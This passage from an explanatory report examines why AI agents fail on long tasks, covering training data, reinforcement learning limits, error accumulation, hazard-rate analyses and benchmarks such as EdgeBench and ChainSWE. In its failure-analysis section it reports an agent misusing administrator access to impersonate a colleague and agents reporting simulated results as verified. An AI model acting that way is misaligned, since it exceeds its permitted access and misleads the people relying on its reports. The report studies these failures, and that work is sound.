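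DeepSWE comes closest to a test of long tasks. Singhal and colleagues describe its tasks as long-horizon, and its designers wrote them from scratch, which makes it less likely that models had seen the answers. Mid-training on 280 billion tokens raised a larger Nemotron model's score from 6.4 to 12.4 per cent after a short fine-tuning, and from 11.7 to 15.7 per cent after the full one. The gain is about twice the usual variation between runs. It is larger than the 1.4 points the model gained on SWE-bench Verified, as expected if process data matters more on harder work. But the model's scores on SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual fell slightly, so the pattern isn't consistent.

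Another experiment tested state-tracking directly with LoCoDiff, in which a model receives the full history of changes to a file and must write out the final version. Singhal and colleagues trained one model on 10 billion tokens of their mix without any edit histories, and another on 10 billion tokens of which half were edit data, including many real file histories. The first model reproduced 1.3 per cent of the files exactly, and the second 29.8 per cent.

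This is the largest effect in the study, and it came from records of work that people had done over time. A base model evidently gets little practice following a long series of changes, and a modest amount of the right text helps a lot. However, improvements on LoCoDiff and similar tests did not reliably predict how well a model would perform as an agent after fine-tuning. Tracking a file when the whole history is on the page may be a different skill from tracking a project when the agent has to decide what to write down.

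## Where training data for long tasks now comes from

Developers generated most of the agent runs that helped models in the mid-training experiments, instead of finding them on the web. Some companies now also buy or record traces of people at work. The cost and effectiveness of these substitutes are evidence of how much the web's shortage of process records matters.

### How a model practises a task

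Reinforcement learning repeats a cycle of four steps. For a reported bug in a software project, the cycle looks like this:

1. Developers build an environment, here a sealed-off copy of the project with tools for reading files, editing them and running commands.
2. The model makes an attempt, working on the bug until it declares the job finished or runs out of time or tokens.
3. A program checks the result with tests that the model hasn't seen. It scores the attempt 1 if every test passes and 0 if any fails.
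4. The training program updates the model's parameters so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely.

In a common version of the last step, the model attempts the same task several times and the program compares each score with the average. If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each passing attempt gets a weight of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and each failing one gets 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. The program then raises the probability of every token the model wrote in a passing attempt and lowers it for those in a failing one, in proportion to these weights. A pointless detour in a passing attempt is therefore reinforced as much as the step that found the bug.

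Finished products are useful in the third step. The tests that come with a pull request, for example, can check whether an agent has fixed the fault. *KLong* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for research, with a pipeline that collects published papers and turns them into scoring rubrics for an agent. So web text can help train models on long work even when it contains no examples of the process. The model has to work out the process itself, and the web text is used to check the result.

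Practice of this kind is only part of what developers do after pretraining. For the largest model in *K2-Horizon*, the team used reinforcement learning to train five experts, in search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions, then merged their parameters into one model. This took 4.7 of the 13.3 days of post-training, and fine-tuning on demonstrations took the other 8.6. Liu and colleagues also began with demonstrations, using thousands of long runs by Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Copying a stronger model is an easy way to get experience of long tasks, but it doesn't explain how the stronger model learned to do them.

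### One score for a long run

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, estimates how little information this method gives a model to learn from. A pass-or-fail score for a whole attempt carries at most one bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Ord estimates that predicting text provides about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining. He takes 10,000 tokens as a reasonable length for an attempt at a hard exam problem, and guesses 1 million for tasks that take people about an hour and a half.

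Suppose a developer has the budget for a model to generate and learn from 1 billion tokens. The last row of the table applies Ord's guess to the average EdgeBench task (57.2 hours), assuming the number of tokens grows in proportion to human time.

| Use of 1 billion tokens | Tokens per attempt | Attempts | Most information available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting text | – | – | about 3 billion bits |
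| Exam problems | 10,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 bits |
| Tasks of about 1.5 hours | 1 million | 1,000 | 1,000 bits |
| Tasks of about 57 hours | 38 million | 26 | 26 bits |

The developer reaches these limits only if the model passes half the time, because otherwise each score carries less than one bit. If 1 per cent of the 1,000 attempts in the third row succeed, the developer gets ten successes and about 81 bits.

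Ord cautions that the figures are upper limits and that a model may learn much less from text. The bits also differ in value, since it is nearly always useful to know whether a task succeeded but rarely useful to know the exact wording of a hasty forum comment. This difference considerably weakens the comparison with pretraining, but has less effect on the comparison between the rows for tasks, where every bit is of the same kind.

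Length also makes each score harder to interpret. Suppose again that an agent has a 1 per cent chance of a fatal mistake at each step, and that its first move is correct. It then passes about 61 per cent of the time with 50 decisions to go, but only about 5 per cent of the time with 300 to go, so training on the longer task will usually penalise the correct first move. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) notes that the same action can earn different final scores from run to run, and that this variance can grow exponentially with the length of the task. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) warns against treating this as a general law, because the size of the effect also depends on how the model's actions vary together and on the baseline the developer compares scores with. It does report one consistent failure, in which agents that received sparse scores settled into repeating safe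 actions.

Some long runs produce no score. In the search tasks that *LexiHorizon* (2026) studies, an agent can fill its context window with search results before it answers, and the run then ends with no answer to check.

Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, described an extreme form of the problem in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Years earlier, he had worked on a project that trained an agent to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse, without a language model. Random clicking almost never earned a reward, so the agent had nothing to learn from. He said developers now train such agents successfully because they start from a pretrained model.

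Reinforcement learning only amplifies behaviour that already earns rewards. If a model trained only on web text occasionally earns rewards on long tasks, it must have learned part of the skill from that text, which counts against the strong version of the argument. Web text may be a poor source of training for long tasks and still make reinforcement learning on them possible.

Ord draws a different conclusion from the same numbers. He expects reinforcement learning to produce deep skills in the areas developers choose and to carry over less to others, whereas pretraining improved thousands of skills nobody had targeted. If he is right, practice on long software tasks would do little for long legal or historical ones. In a later preprint, *How well does reinforcement learning scale?*, he used benchmark results from OpenAI's reasoning models to estimate that matching the gain from 100 times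 more computing at the time of use typically takes 10,000 times more computing in reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that this estimate rests on little data and that reinforcement learning has probably become much more efficient since those models. Epoch AI agrees that extra computing at the time of use is often more efficient for a task the model can already do sometimes, but adds that more reinforcement learning can make new tasks possible.

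### Shorter tasks and finer scores

Ord's objection assumes that a model has to learn long tasks by doing long tasks. If it could learn from short tasks and apply the skill to long ones, training would cost much less.

In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of length by building tasks with identical rules and identical reasoning at each decision, varying only the number of actions an agent needed to finish. Longer sequences alone made training severely unstable, because agents rarely stumbled on a success and the final score didn't identify the decisions that mattered. According to the paper's lay summary, letting the agent take larger actions that bundle several steps and dividing the goal into subgoals improved performance on Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour, and web navigation. Agents that trained on the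 shorter versions also often handled longer ones with no further training.

The short and long versions of each task were equally familiar to the model, so what the web contains can't explain the gap between them. This counts against the view that missing text alone makes long tasks hard. But the study measured how hard it is to learn long tasks by trial and error, which developers depend on partly because they lack records to copy. Length and missing text could both contribute to the difficulty.

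Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *h1*, built long problems by chaining short ones. In their example, a babysitter who earns $12 an hour works for 50 minutes and makes $10. The next problem sets the price of a wallet at ten times that answer and asks how much more money a girl needs to buy it. The answer is $5. In the last problem, a man writes a letter of that many pages to each of two friends twice a week, which comes to 1,040 pages a year. Only the final answer counts towards the score.

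A Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters solved 82.8 per cent of single problems. If its errors were independent, it would have solved 0.828² = 68.6 per cent of chains of two, but it solved 35.1 per cent. Motwani and colleagues trained it in stages, starting with single problems and working up to chains of five. The table gives the percentage of chains solved. The figure for chains of three after training comes from a model trained only on chains of up to three.

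| Problems in the chain | Expected if errors were independent | Before training | After training in stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68.5 | 35.1 | 58.5 |
| 3 | 56.8 | 20.1 | 37.8 |
| 4 | 47.0 | 6.7 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 38.9 | 3.6 | 9.8 |

Training only on single problems raised the score on pairs to 39.4 per cent but did not improve results on longer chains. Training only on chains of five failed because the model had too few successes to learn from, and training on a random mixture of lengths also failed. The order mattered because each stage made the next one easy enough to learn from. After training on chains of up to three, the model solved 15.6 per cent of chains of four, which gave it enough successes to start from, more than twice as many as a rate of 6.7 per cent would.

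Motwani and colleagues conclude that carrying results forward is a separate skill from getting each step right. This skill is close to state-tracking, a part of the argument that accumulating errors alone do not explain. The same method raised accuracy on harder mathematics tests by as much as 2.06 times. Still, the trained model failed nine in ten chains of five problems, and passing one number along is much simpler than remembering why a team dropped a design three weeks ago.

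Other results on transfer are worse. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter model learned to complete four-stage workflows perfectly by imitating correct examples, but then completed only 25 per cent of eight-stage workflows and no sixteen-stage ones. Even when given the correct earlier steps, it chose the right action after stage four only 68.8 per cent of the time in the eight-stage workflows and 50.4 per cent in the sixteen-stage ones, so its own accumulated mistakes can't be the whole cause. Training directly on the longer workflows changed the result. But longer workflows also accumulate more and larger files, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the files from the effect of length. The files may explain the conflict with Kim and colleagues, whose longer tasks required more moves of the same kind.

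The other reply to Ord is to extract more than one bit from each attempt. He considers partial credit himself, but doubts that a model could use more than a few bits of it. The more immediate benefit may be that fewer attempts are wasted. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) reports that its finer scoring let training use around 95 per cent of runs, compared with around 0.2 per cent under a single final score. Its training runs were at most about 8,000 tokens long, so the method has not yet been tested on anything like a day's work.

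Most of the field now gives agents feedback on each step of a long task instead of one final verdict. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, surveyed 1,547 papers and found this change in both training and testing. They warn that if developers train and test agents on the same idea of progress, the training and the tests can be wrong in the same way. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) argues that a single final score can still be enough for long interactive tasks, and that the apparent ceiling on small models comes from faults in common training practice.

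Developers have also been training agents on longer runs. *KLong* first trains an agent to imitate pieces of long recorded runs, then applies reinforcement learning with progressively longer time limits. *CompactionRL* (2026) handles runs that outgrow the context window by training agents through compaction, in which the agent condenses its earlier work and continues. The method raised one open model's score on SWE-bench Verified by 7.0 points, and the developers of GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, adopted it.

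Training on longer runs has drawbacks besides the extra computing. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compared models trained on recorded runs of different maximum lengths, labelled 4K to 16K. Models trained on the shortest runs gave up too early, while those trained on the longest were the best at recovering from trouble but kept working when they should have stopped. On one easy task, the 8K model succeeded in five of eight attempts and the 16K model in three, using nearly twice as many turns. In some failed attempts at another task, the 16K model wrote a working script and then broke it while fixing a formatting detail. Models seem to need to learn when nothing is wrong, as well as how to recover from mistakes. The K2 Team saw a related problem in its small models, which became prone to repetitive loops after extensive training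 on long tasks and needed an extra stage of training to fix this.

### Recordings of people at work

People leave traces of their work that never reach the web as text, most obviously video. In 2022 OpenAI published Video PreTraining, a method for training a model to play Minecraft from online videos of people playing. The videos show a whole session in order, including mistakes, but not which keys the player pressed. OpenAI paid contractors to play while software recorded their keystrokes and mouse movements, trained a model to infer these inputs from the video, and used it to label a far larger amount of online video. A second model learned to play by imitating the labeled videos. After reinforcement learning, it could make diamond tools, which takes a skilled player about 20 minutes.

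So the web does hold records of process, but they are in video, which ordinary language model pretraining doesn't use. The missing key presses were also easy to infer. A key press has a visible effect a moment later, so looking ahead in the video improves the guess. Someone reconstructing the thoughts behind a published proof has no such evidence.

In 2026 Meta tried to record office work directly. The Tech Portal's *Meta reportedly begins tracking employee mouse and keyboard activity to train AI* (2026), relaying a Reuters report, described software that logs employees' mouse movements, clicks and typing in approved work applications. News Ghana's *Meta to Track Employee Keystrokes and Mouse Clicks for AI Training* quotes Meta spokesperson Andy Stone, who confirmed the purpose, saying models "need real examples of how people actually use" computers. The memo to staff gave dropdown menus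 and keyboard shortcuts as examples of what models still got wrong. These take seconds to use, so the stated aim had little to do with long tasks.

The records may have been richer than that. Jacobs, in *Meta's AI training effort is capturing employee emails and browsing history*, reports that the tool covered more than 200 applications and websites, according to internal documents seen by Reuters. Meta acknowledged in a document that the tool captured emails and chats with US staff who had it enabled. Some employees claimed that it also logged code changes, browsing history and clipboard use, which would be close to a complete record of the work process. A spokesperson called their account "fundamentally inaccurate". According to IBTimes UK's *Companies Are Selling Employees' Private Slack Messages and Emails to Train AI*, Meta later suspended the project after data it had meant to anonymise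 became visible more widely inside the company than intended.

Other developers have bought records that already exist. Magyar Nemzet's *Becsődölt cégek alkalmazottainak levelezését árusítják a mesterséges intelligencia edzőtermének* (2026) reports that SimpleClosure, a startup that helps failing companies wind down, told Forbes it had processed about 100 sales of companies' internal communications in a year, at $10,000 to $100,000 each. Realtid's *AI-bolag vill ha dina jobbmejl*, citing Business Insider, reports that some offers reach $2 million and that law and accounting records are in particular demand.

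The largest case in these reports is Google's proposed purchase of data from Spirit Airlines, which stopped flying in May 2026. Google offered $10 million for an archive of about 100 million emails and 500 million Microsoft Teams messages, or less than two cents a message. Google said it didn't want personal information and that an independent company would remove or disguise it. IBTimes UK reports that more than 120 US lawmakers urged both companies to protect former employees' privacy.

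Email and chat archives have what web text most lacks. They follow one piece of work for months, including its changes of plan, and replies to messages serve as a form of feedback. They also have gaps, because people settle many things in meetings and by telephone, and removing personal details may make it unclear who decided what. Their size is less of an advantage than it sounds. At a guessed average of 50 tokens per message, the whole Spirit archive would come to 30 billion tokens, a third of NVIDIA's collection of agent runs.

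Some of the data companies collect is still finished work. According to News Ghana, OpenAI asked contractors to upload presentations and spreadsheets from previous jobs. None of these reports include results from a model trained on workplace records, but they are good evidence that AI developers think such records are scarce and worth paying for.

### Why people need so few examples

People can finish a long project without first reading a million records of other people's projects. A doctoral student, for example, may complete a thesis after one or two smaller pieces of research. Critics take this as a sign that the shortage of examples isn't the real obstacle. They argue that current models learn very inefficiently from experience and mostly don't adapt while they work, as people do.

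One reply is that people have had more practice than this suggests. Those who do research projects well have usually done a few of similar length before, and students who have written only short essays tend to struggle with their first long one. People do need fewer examples than models, but that is true of everything they learn, not only long tasks.

Another reply is that evolution may have given humans some innate grasp of how to pursue a distant goal, which later experience builds on. A language model starts without it and would have to learn it from data, but no good body of data on long-term action exists. Karpathy made a similar comparison in the interview with Patel, calling pretraining a "crappy evolution" that gets a model to the point where practice can work. Patel objected that evolution passes on a way of finding knowledge more than knowledge itself. Karpathy answered that pretraining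 supplies both, and that the knowledge may be holding agents back, since they do poorly when they have to go beyond what exists on the internet.

The evolutionary reply is hard to test. If it is right, and inherited structure can stand in for thousands of examples, a large stock of process records is only one way to acquire the skill. A model with a better method of learning on the job might need very few of them. Such a method might build on the way models use their context window. Karpathy compares what a model learned in training to a hazy memory of something it read a year ago, and what is in its context window to working memory. A model that could learn from its first week on a project as readily as it uses a page in its context would be much closer to the doctoral student.

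The human case therefore counts against a claim that people often attach to the strong version, that a learner must see a great deal of long work before it can do any. It doesn't count against the strong version itself, which is about what finished text can teach, because people don't learn to run long projects by reading finished ones either. Someone who had read a thousand theses but never tried to write anything longer than a page would probably do badly at first, and would learn more from that attempt than from reading another thousand theses.

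## How and why agents fail on long tasks

If long tasks are hard because models have seen few records of how people work through them, models should manage most single steps but lose track of earlier decisions and stick with approaches that have stopped working. They should also do worse after something goes wrong, since finished text rarely shows anyone recovering. The simplest rival explanation is that small errors add up over more steps, which could happen without these patterns or a shortage of process records.

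### Small errors over many steps

If an agent makes a fatal error with probability *e* at each step, independently of earlier steps, it gets through *n* steps with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. It succeeds half the time when (1 − *e*)ⁿ = 0.5, which gives *n* = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − *e*). When *e* is small, ln(1 − *e*) is close to −*e*, so *n* is about 0.69/*e*.

| Error rate per step | Success over 10 steps | Success over 100 steps | Success over 500 steps | Length at 50% success |
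|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.7% | 69 steps |
| 0.1% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 60.6% | 693 steps |

Cutting an agent's error rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent per step raises its chance of getting a ten-step exam question right by about nine percentage points, but it makes the tasks it can complete half the time ten times as long.

The formula assumes that an agent can't undo an error. If an agent makes an error at 1 per cent of steps but repairs nine in ten, its effective error rate is 0.1 per cent, and it has an even chance of completing 693 steps instead of 69. The missing-data argument could therefore be right even if the formula holds, if a shortage of process records keeps the repair rate low. An error rate that rises during a run, or after a mistake, would count against the pure form of the rival explanation.

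In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of 10,664 agent runs, success fell geometrically with task length, as the formula predicts. The rate of decline depended almost as much on the kind of task as on the model. Of three tasks the study compared closely, success fell fastest on Cipher, where a single wrong edit early on spoils every later step.

### Models that do worse after their own mistakes

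*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption of a constant error rate with a task that requires no knowledge or planning. Each model received a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn the prompt named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

All but the two smallest models got the first turn right every time. Yet even the best, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, fell below 50 per cent success within 15 turns. By the formula, that is an average error rate of at least 4.5 per cent per turn. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. Accuracy per turn still declined, so the model was making new mistakes as well as carrying old ones forward.

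As a run goes on, the text grows longer and contains more mistakes. To separate the two effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's history with one that contained wrong answers at a rate they chose, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with no wrong answers in the history, accuracy was below its starting level, which is the effect of length. This effect was largely absent in models with more than 200 billion parameters. But all the models, including the largest, did worse as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, which they call self-conditioning.

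They suggest that it comes from learning to predict the next token. After a page of wrong sums, the most likely next line is another wrong sum. If so, the lack of process records may be part of the cause, because a model trained on many records of people making and correcting mistakes would be more likely to predict a correction. The experiment can't confirm this because it didn't vary the training text.

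Qwen3 models that reason before answering, a habit strengthened by reinforcement learning, showed no self-conditioning even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have made them less inclined to continue whatever text they see. Or the cause may be that the software removes old reasoning from the history, so the model approaches each turn afresh. The models' reasoning didn't refer back to earlier turns, and deleting the history also helped models that don't reason first, which favours the second explanation. The published abstract of *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* claims only that thinking "mitigates" the effect.

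A model keeping a running total can start afresh because it needs only the latest total. But an agent that forgot the history of a software project would forget why the team had rejected the obvious design. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their task repeats one action and doesn't credit a model for correcting itself. The task gives good evidence that earlier mistakes can cause later ones, but little evidence of how often this happens in real work.

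### Does the failure rate change during a task?

METR's tests measure a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the error-accumulation idea to these tests by replacing steps with human minutes. He proposed that each agent has a constant chance of failing per minute of human work. Its success rate would then fall exponentially as tasks get longer, with its time horizon as the half-life. An agent that succeeds at half of all one-hour tasks would succeed at a quarter of two-hour tasks.

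The proposal implies that the tasks an agent completes 80 per cent of the time should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32 times as long as those it completes half the time. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. But METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that models' 80 per cent horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50 per cent horizons, which gives ratios of 0.17 to 0.25, all below the predicted 0.32.

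People did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. They succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours, which implies about 6 per cent at 12 hours, but they actually succeeded more than 20 per cent of the time at that length. Ord thought people might be better at repairing earlier failures, as a defender of the missing-data argument would expect. He also noted that a mixture of stronger and weaker people would produce the same pattern.

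In February 2026, Ord changed his mind about agents, concluding in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that their failure rate falls as a task goes on. He was convinced by a reanalysis of METR's data that fitted a more flexible curve, in which the chance of success on a task of length *t* is exp(−(*t*/*s*)^*k*). Here *s* sets the scale, and the failure rate falls if *k* is below 1, stays constant if *k* is 1 and rises if *k* is above 1. Every model had a *k* below 1, most of them near 0.6, and people had a *k* of about 0.37. The table compares three hypothetical workers who all succeed at half of one-hour tasks.

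| Shape of the curve | Success on 6-minute tasks | Success on 10-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate (*k* = 1) | 93% | 0.1% |
| Typical agent (*k* = 0.6) | 84% | 6% |
| People (*k* = 0.37) | 74% | 20% |

A falling failure rate would be evidence against the idea that agents become more likely to fail as they work. But tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty, and that alone can make the rate appear to fall. Suppose an agent has a half-life of ten hours on half of all tasks and one hour on the other half. It succeeds at 72 per cent of one-hour tasks. At a constant failure rate, it would then succeed at 7 per cent of eight-hour tasks, but it succeeds at 29 per cent, almost all of them the easier kind. The failure rate is constant for each kind of task, but the average rate appears to fall over time.

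Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that it can't be ruled out from curves of this kind. Any such curve with an apparently falling failure rate could also come from tasks that each have a constant or even rising rate.

Zhao then uses METR's published data on repeated runs of the same task. If the failure rate is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed twice at a task as to succeed once at a task twice as long. If the rate rises during a task, doubling the length lowers the chance of success more than requiring a second run does, so two successes are as likely as one success on a task less than twice as long. None of Zhao's main analyses gave clear evidence of a falling rate. For the five leading models in METR's first data release, comparisons between runs from different batches suggested a rising rate.

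The second release gave a weaker result. The same comparison was possible for only five leading models, and three of them showed a rising rate. When Zhao kept only the tasks that people had been timed on and compared all pairs of runs, none of the ten leading models clearly showed a rising rate. The method also assumes that runs are independent and that the spread of difficulty is the same at every length, which can't be confirmed from the data. And a rising rate might mean only that tasks become harder for agents faster than they become longer for people.

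So METR's curves fit agents that get worse during a task about as well as agents that don't. To find out whether agents get worse, researchers would have to test them on the same work at several lengths.

### Five explanations for the same curve

Error accumulation is only one of the rival explanations. At least five features of long tasks could make them harder for a model, and missing process records would explain some of these difficulties better than others.

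| What long tasks have more of | How an agent fails | Would missing process records explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement | It meets the written requirements but makes poor design choices, or needs to consult someone about what they want | Partly, because finished products show good design but not how somebody chose it |
| Narrow expertise | It lacks specialised know-how that is hard to look up | Only if experts never wrote the know-how down, which is a gap in subject matter more than in process |
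| Chances to fail | Random slips add up | No, except where it fails to repair them |
| Unfamiliar context | It meets far more of its own output than it saw in training, and may start to continue its own mistakes | Yes |
| Time and resources to manage | It misjudges how long things take, or keeps pursuing a failing approach | Largely, because finished work hides the decision to give up |

The row on unfamiliar context is the closest to the argument, but even a complete record of how people work would not show a model what its own output looks like after ten million tokens. Human records would therefore be a partial remedy at best.

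Narrow expertise is a weak explanation for METR's results, because models know a great deal about software and machine learning. It may matter more in other kinds of work. Random slips can't fully explain the results either, because models have different time horizons in different fields, which the number of chances to fail doesn't explain.

These explanations can also be true at the same time. An agent that misjudges its time may rush a step, make a mistake and then build on it, and a single pass-or-fail result would look the same whichever of these mattered most.

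### Comparing a long run with its parts

To separate the causes, one can measure how well an agent does each stage of a long task on its own and then see how much worse it does on the whole. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, propose a standard way to do this. A tester first divides the task into stages, each with its own check. The agent attempts each stage from a clean starting point at which all the earlier work is correct. Multiplying the success rates predicts how often the agent would complete the whole task if length added nothing but more chances to fail. The tester then runs the agent on the whole task and compares:

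horizon residual = ln(predicted success ÷ actual success)

If an agent succeeds at each of four repairs 80 per cent of the time when it attempts them separately, its predicted rate of completing all four is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. If it completes all four only 10 per cent of the time, it succeeds about a quarter as often as predicted, and the residual is ln(0.41 ÷ 0.10), or about 1.41. A residual of zero means that error accumulation explains the whole drop in success. A negative residual means that the agent does better over the whole run than predicted, perhaps because it goes back and repairs mistakes.

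A rough calculation from the chained word problems of Motwani and colleagues, described earlier, gives a residual of about 2.4 for their model on chains of five before training. If its accuracy on single problems stayed the same, the residual fell to about 1.4 after training in stages. Practice on longer problems seems to have removed some of the extra difficulty, but much of it remained.

Agents also do much worse on real software when they have to build on their own earlier work. Peng and colleagues cite ChainSWE, a test of 100 chains of related bugs, in which agents fixed 58.9 per cent of bugs when each one began from a correct version of the code, but 36.5 per cent when they started from their own earlier changes. Of 663 failures on later bugs, 318 were on bugs that the same systems could fix from the correct version. In SWE-Milestone, which covers 98 stages of work in seven projects,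 agents scored about 80 per cent or higher when they did the stages separately, and at best 38 per cent when they worked through them continuously.

Neither study calculated a residual, because neither multiplied the stage scores along the chain of work. The clean starting points may also make the stages too easy. Telling an agent to "change the data model" gives away part of the plan it would otherwise have to work out. A large residual also doesn't show what caused it, since bad code left by an earlier step, a crowded context window and a forgotten goal would all produce one. Peng and colleagues found no published study that carries out their whole procedure.

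If the missing-data argument is right, training on process records should shrink the residual as well as raise scores on single stages. Nobody seems to have tested this. A developer that already has two versions of a model, one with agent runs in its mid-training and one without, could do so fairly easily. If the version trained on agent runs did better at every stage but had the same residual, it would have learned the steps of long work but not how to join them together.

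### Where the errors enter

Reading failed runs from start to finish gives more direct evidence about causes. In one run described in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent, which was logged into the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

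To measure such failures more widely, the team studied 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems, mostly on answering questions. They had a language model, Claude, read each run and record where the fatal error entered, when it became visible, and whether anything in the run contradicted it.

In the question-answering runs, errors entered at a median of 18 per cent of the way through, and the median gap before they became visible was 67 per cent of the run. Across all 95 runs, 68 contained evidence against the error before the failure. Agents never mentioned this evidence in 41 of those runs, and in 19 they acknowledged it but carried on. One agent noted that the distances it was using were "simulated" and still reported the result as verified. Agents or tools flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response in any of the 95 fully removed the mistake. Typically, an agent changed its next action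 but kept the belief that had caused the problem.

Agents made new plans without returning to the decision that had gone wrong, as the missing-data argument predicts. This also agrees with the tests on untuned models, which were better at admitting their errors than at fixing them. Restoring an agent to its state before the mistake would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs, because in most of the others the mistake was in the plan or the instructions, which the agent would have followed again.

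The early errors are also some evidence that the failure rate falls within a run. If the rate were constant, a median error 18 per cent of the way through would imply that agents succeed in only about one run in 40. However, the annotators recorded the earliest error that led to each failure, and plans come first, so the result may mostly show that bad plans lead to failure.

Several limitations weaken the conclusions. The sample includes no successful runs, so it can't show whether successful agents ignore less evidence. Most of the runs are also short, since the larger group comes from a collection where the median run has about ten steps, far less than a day's work. No human checked the full set of annotations, although in 59 per cent of the comparable runs the model identified an error within one step of the one human annotators had blamed. More than half of the longer runs ended when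 a content filter stopped the program and the surrounding software invented an answer, a failure unrelated to how agents learn.

### Learning during the run

An agent might make up for the shortage of process records by learning from its own attempts during a task. ByteDance's Seed group built *EdgeBench* to measure this kind of learning. Its day-long tasks range from scientific data analysis to office work and games, and the longest represents 320 hours of expert effort. The agent can run its own tests as often as it likes, and can also submit its work to a separate judge that scores it against hidden criteria. A run's score is its best result so far, out of 100.

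Such a score can rise through luck alone, because more attempts give more chances of a high score. To test this, the group gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the same 12 hours on each of 17 tasks in two ways. In one, it worked continuously and kept its files and the judge's feedback. In the other, it made six two-hour attempts, each from scratch, and kept only the best result. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 and the restarts averaged 36.1.

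This result goes against the simplest account of error accumulation, in which a longer run only gathers mistakes and a fresh start should help. However, the score is the agent's best so far, so damage done in hour ten can't lower a score reached in hour nine. A customer who receives the final version of a payment system would also receive the later mistakes. The result also seems to conflict with ChainSWE, where agents did worse when they built on their own work. The difference is probably feedback. In EdgeBench an agent can find out which of its changes helped and go back to the best version, while in ChainSWE it had to keep whatever it had done.

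Keeping notes in files doesn't fully make up for a small context window. On 42 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 5.8 points higher with a window of 1 million tokens than with one of 200,000 after two hours, and 4.4 points higher after twelve, although both versions could save files and summaries outside the window.

One run gives a detailed example of an agent learning on the job. A GPT-5.5 agent had 12 hours to reproduce the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. It submitted work 224 times, and only 27 submissions raised its best score by at least a tenth of a point. When its attempts to match the signal stalled, it broke the problem into smaller parts. Later it noticed that the largest errors came from one component and spent most of an hour on it. Its score rose from 42.8 to 67.0. In effect, the agent wrote its own process record, including about 200 submissions that improved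 its score little or not at all, and used that record to decide what to try next.

Learning of this kind can replace some training data. No corpus contains the quirks of a particular company's software, so an agent has to discover them while working, as a new employee would. It is less clear that an agent can learn the general skill of long work this way, because it needs part of that skill to learn at all. It must notice which feedback matters, keep a working version safe, and give up failed approaches. According to ByteDance, weaker agents often kept searching in directions that the feedback had already ruled out.

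How well agents learn during a run also seems to depend on their training. On 18 tasks where the models' first attempts scored about the same, the group measured how much each model improved in two hours. The gain rose about eightfold between GPT-5-Codex, released in September 2025, and GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. The newer models didn't simply start with better knowledge of these tasks, and more frequent submissions don't fully explain the increase. The comparison can't show what in their training made the difference.

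Learning during a run also requires frequent, reliable feedback. A lawyer can't submit a draft to the court 224 times to see which version does best. If the first real test comes after three months, an agent has no such feedback to learn from in the meantime, so it would need to know beforehand how such work usually goes wrong.

### Projects that lasted days

Some of the same habits appear in actual projects. In 2025 Anthropic described two ways its long-running agents failed on software projects. Some attempted everything at once instead of working in parts, and others stopped early with much of the work still to do. Both habits make sense for a model that has learned mainly from finished products, because in such text a program appears all at once and is nearly always complete. Very little of it shows a developer stopping for the day with a third of the features built and a note about where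 to start tomorrow. The same habits could also come from post-training on short tasks, where finishing in one session is usually right.

SWE-Marathon, a test cited by Peng and colleagues, gives a rough idea of how often agents complete whole projects alone. No combination of model and software completed more than 30 per cent of its 20 project-sized tasks. Agents that filled their context windows and had to condense their earlier work failed in all 71 attempts, while 8.9 per cent of the other attempts succeeded. Condensing may have caused these failures by losing facts the agents needed, but the agents that filled their context windows may also have been the ones already struggling.

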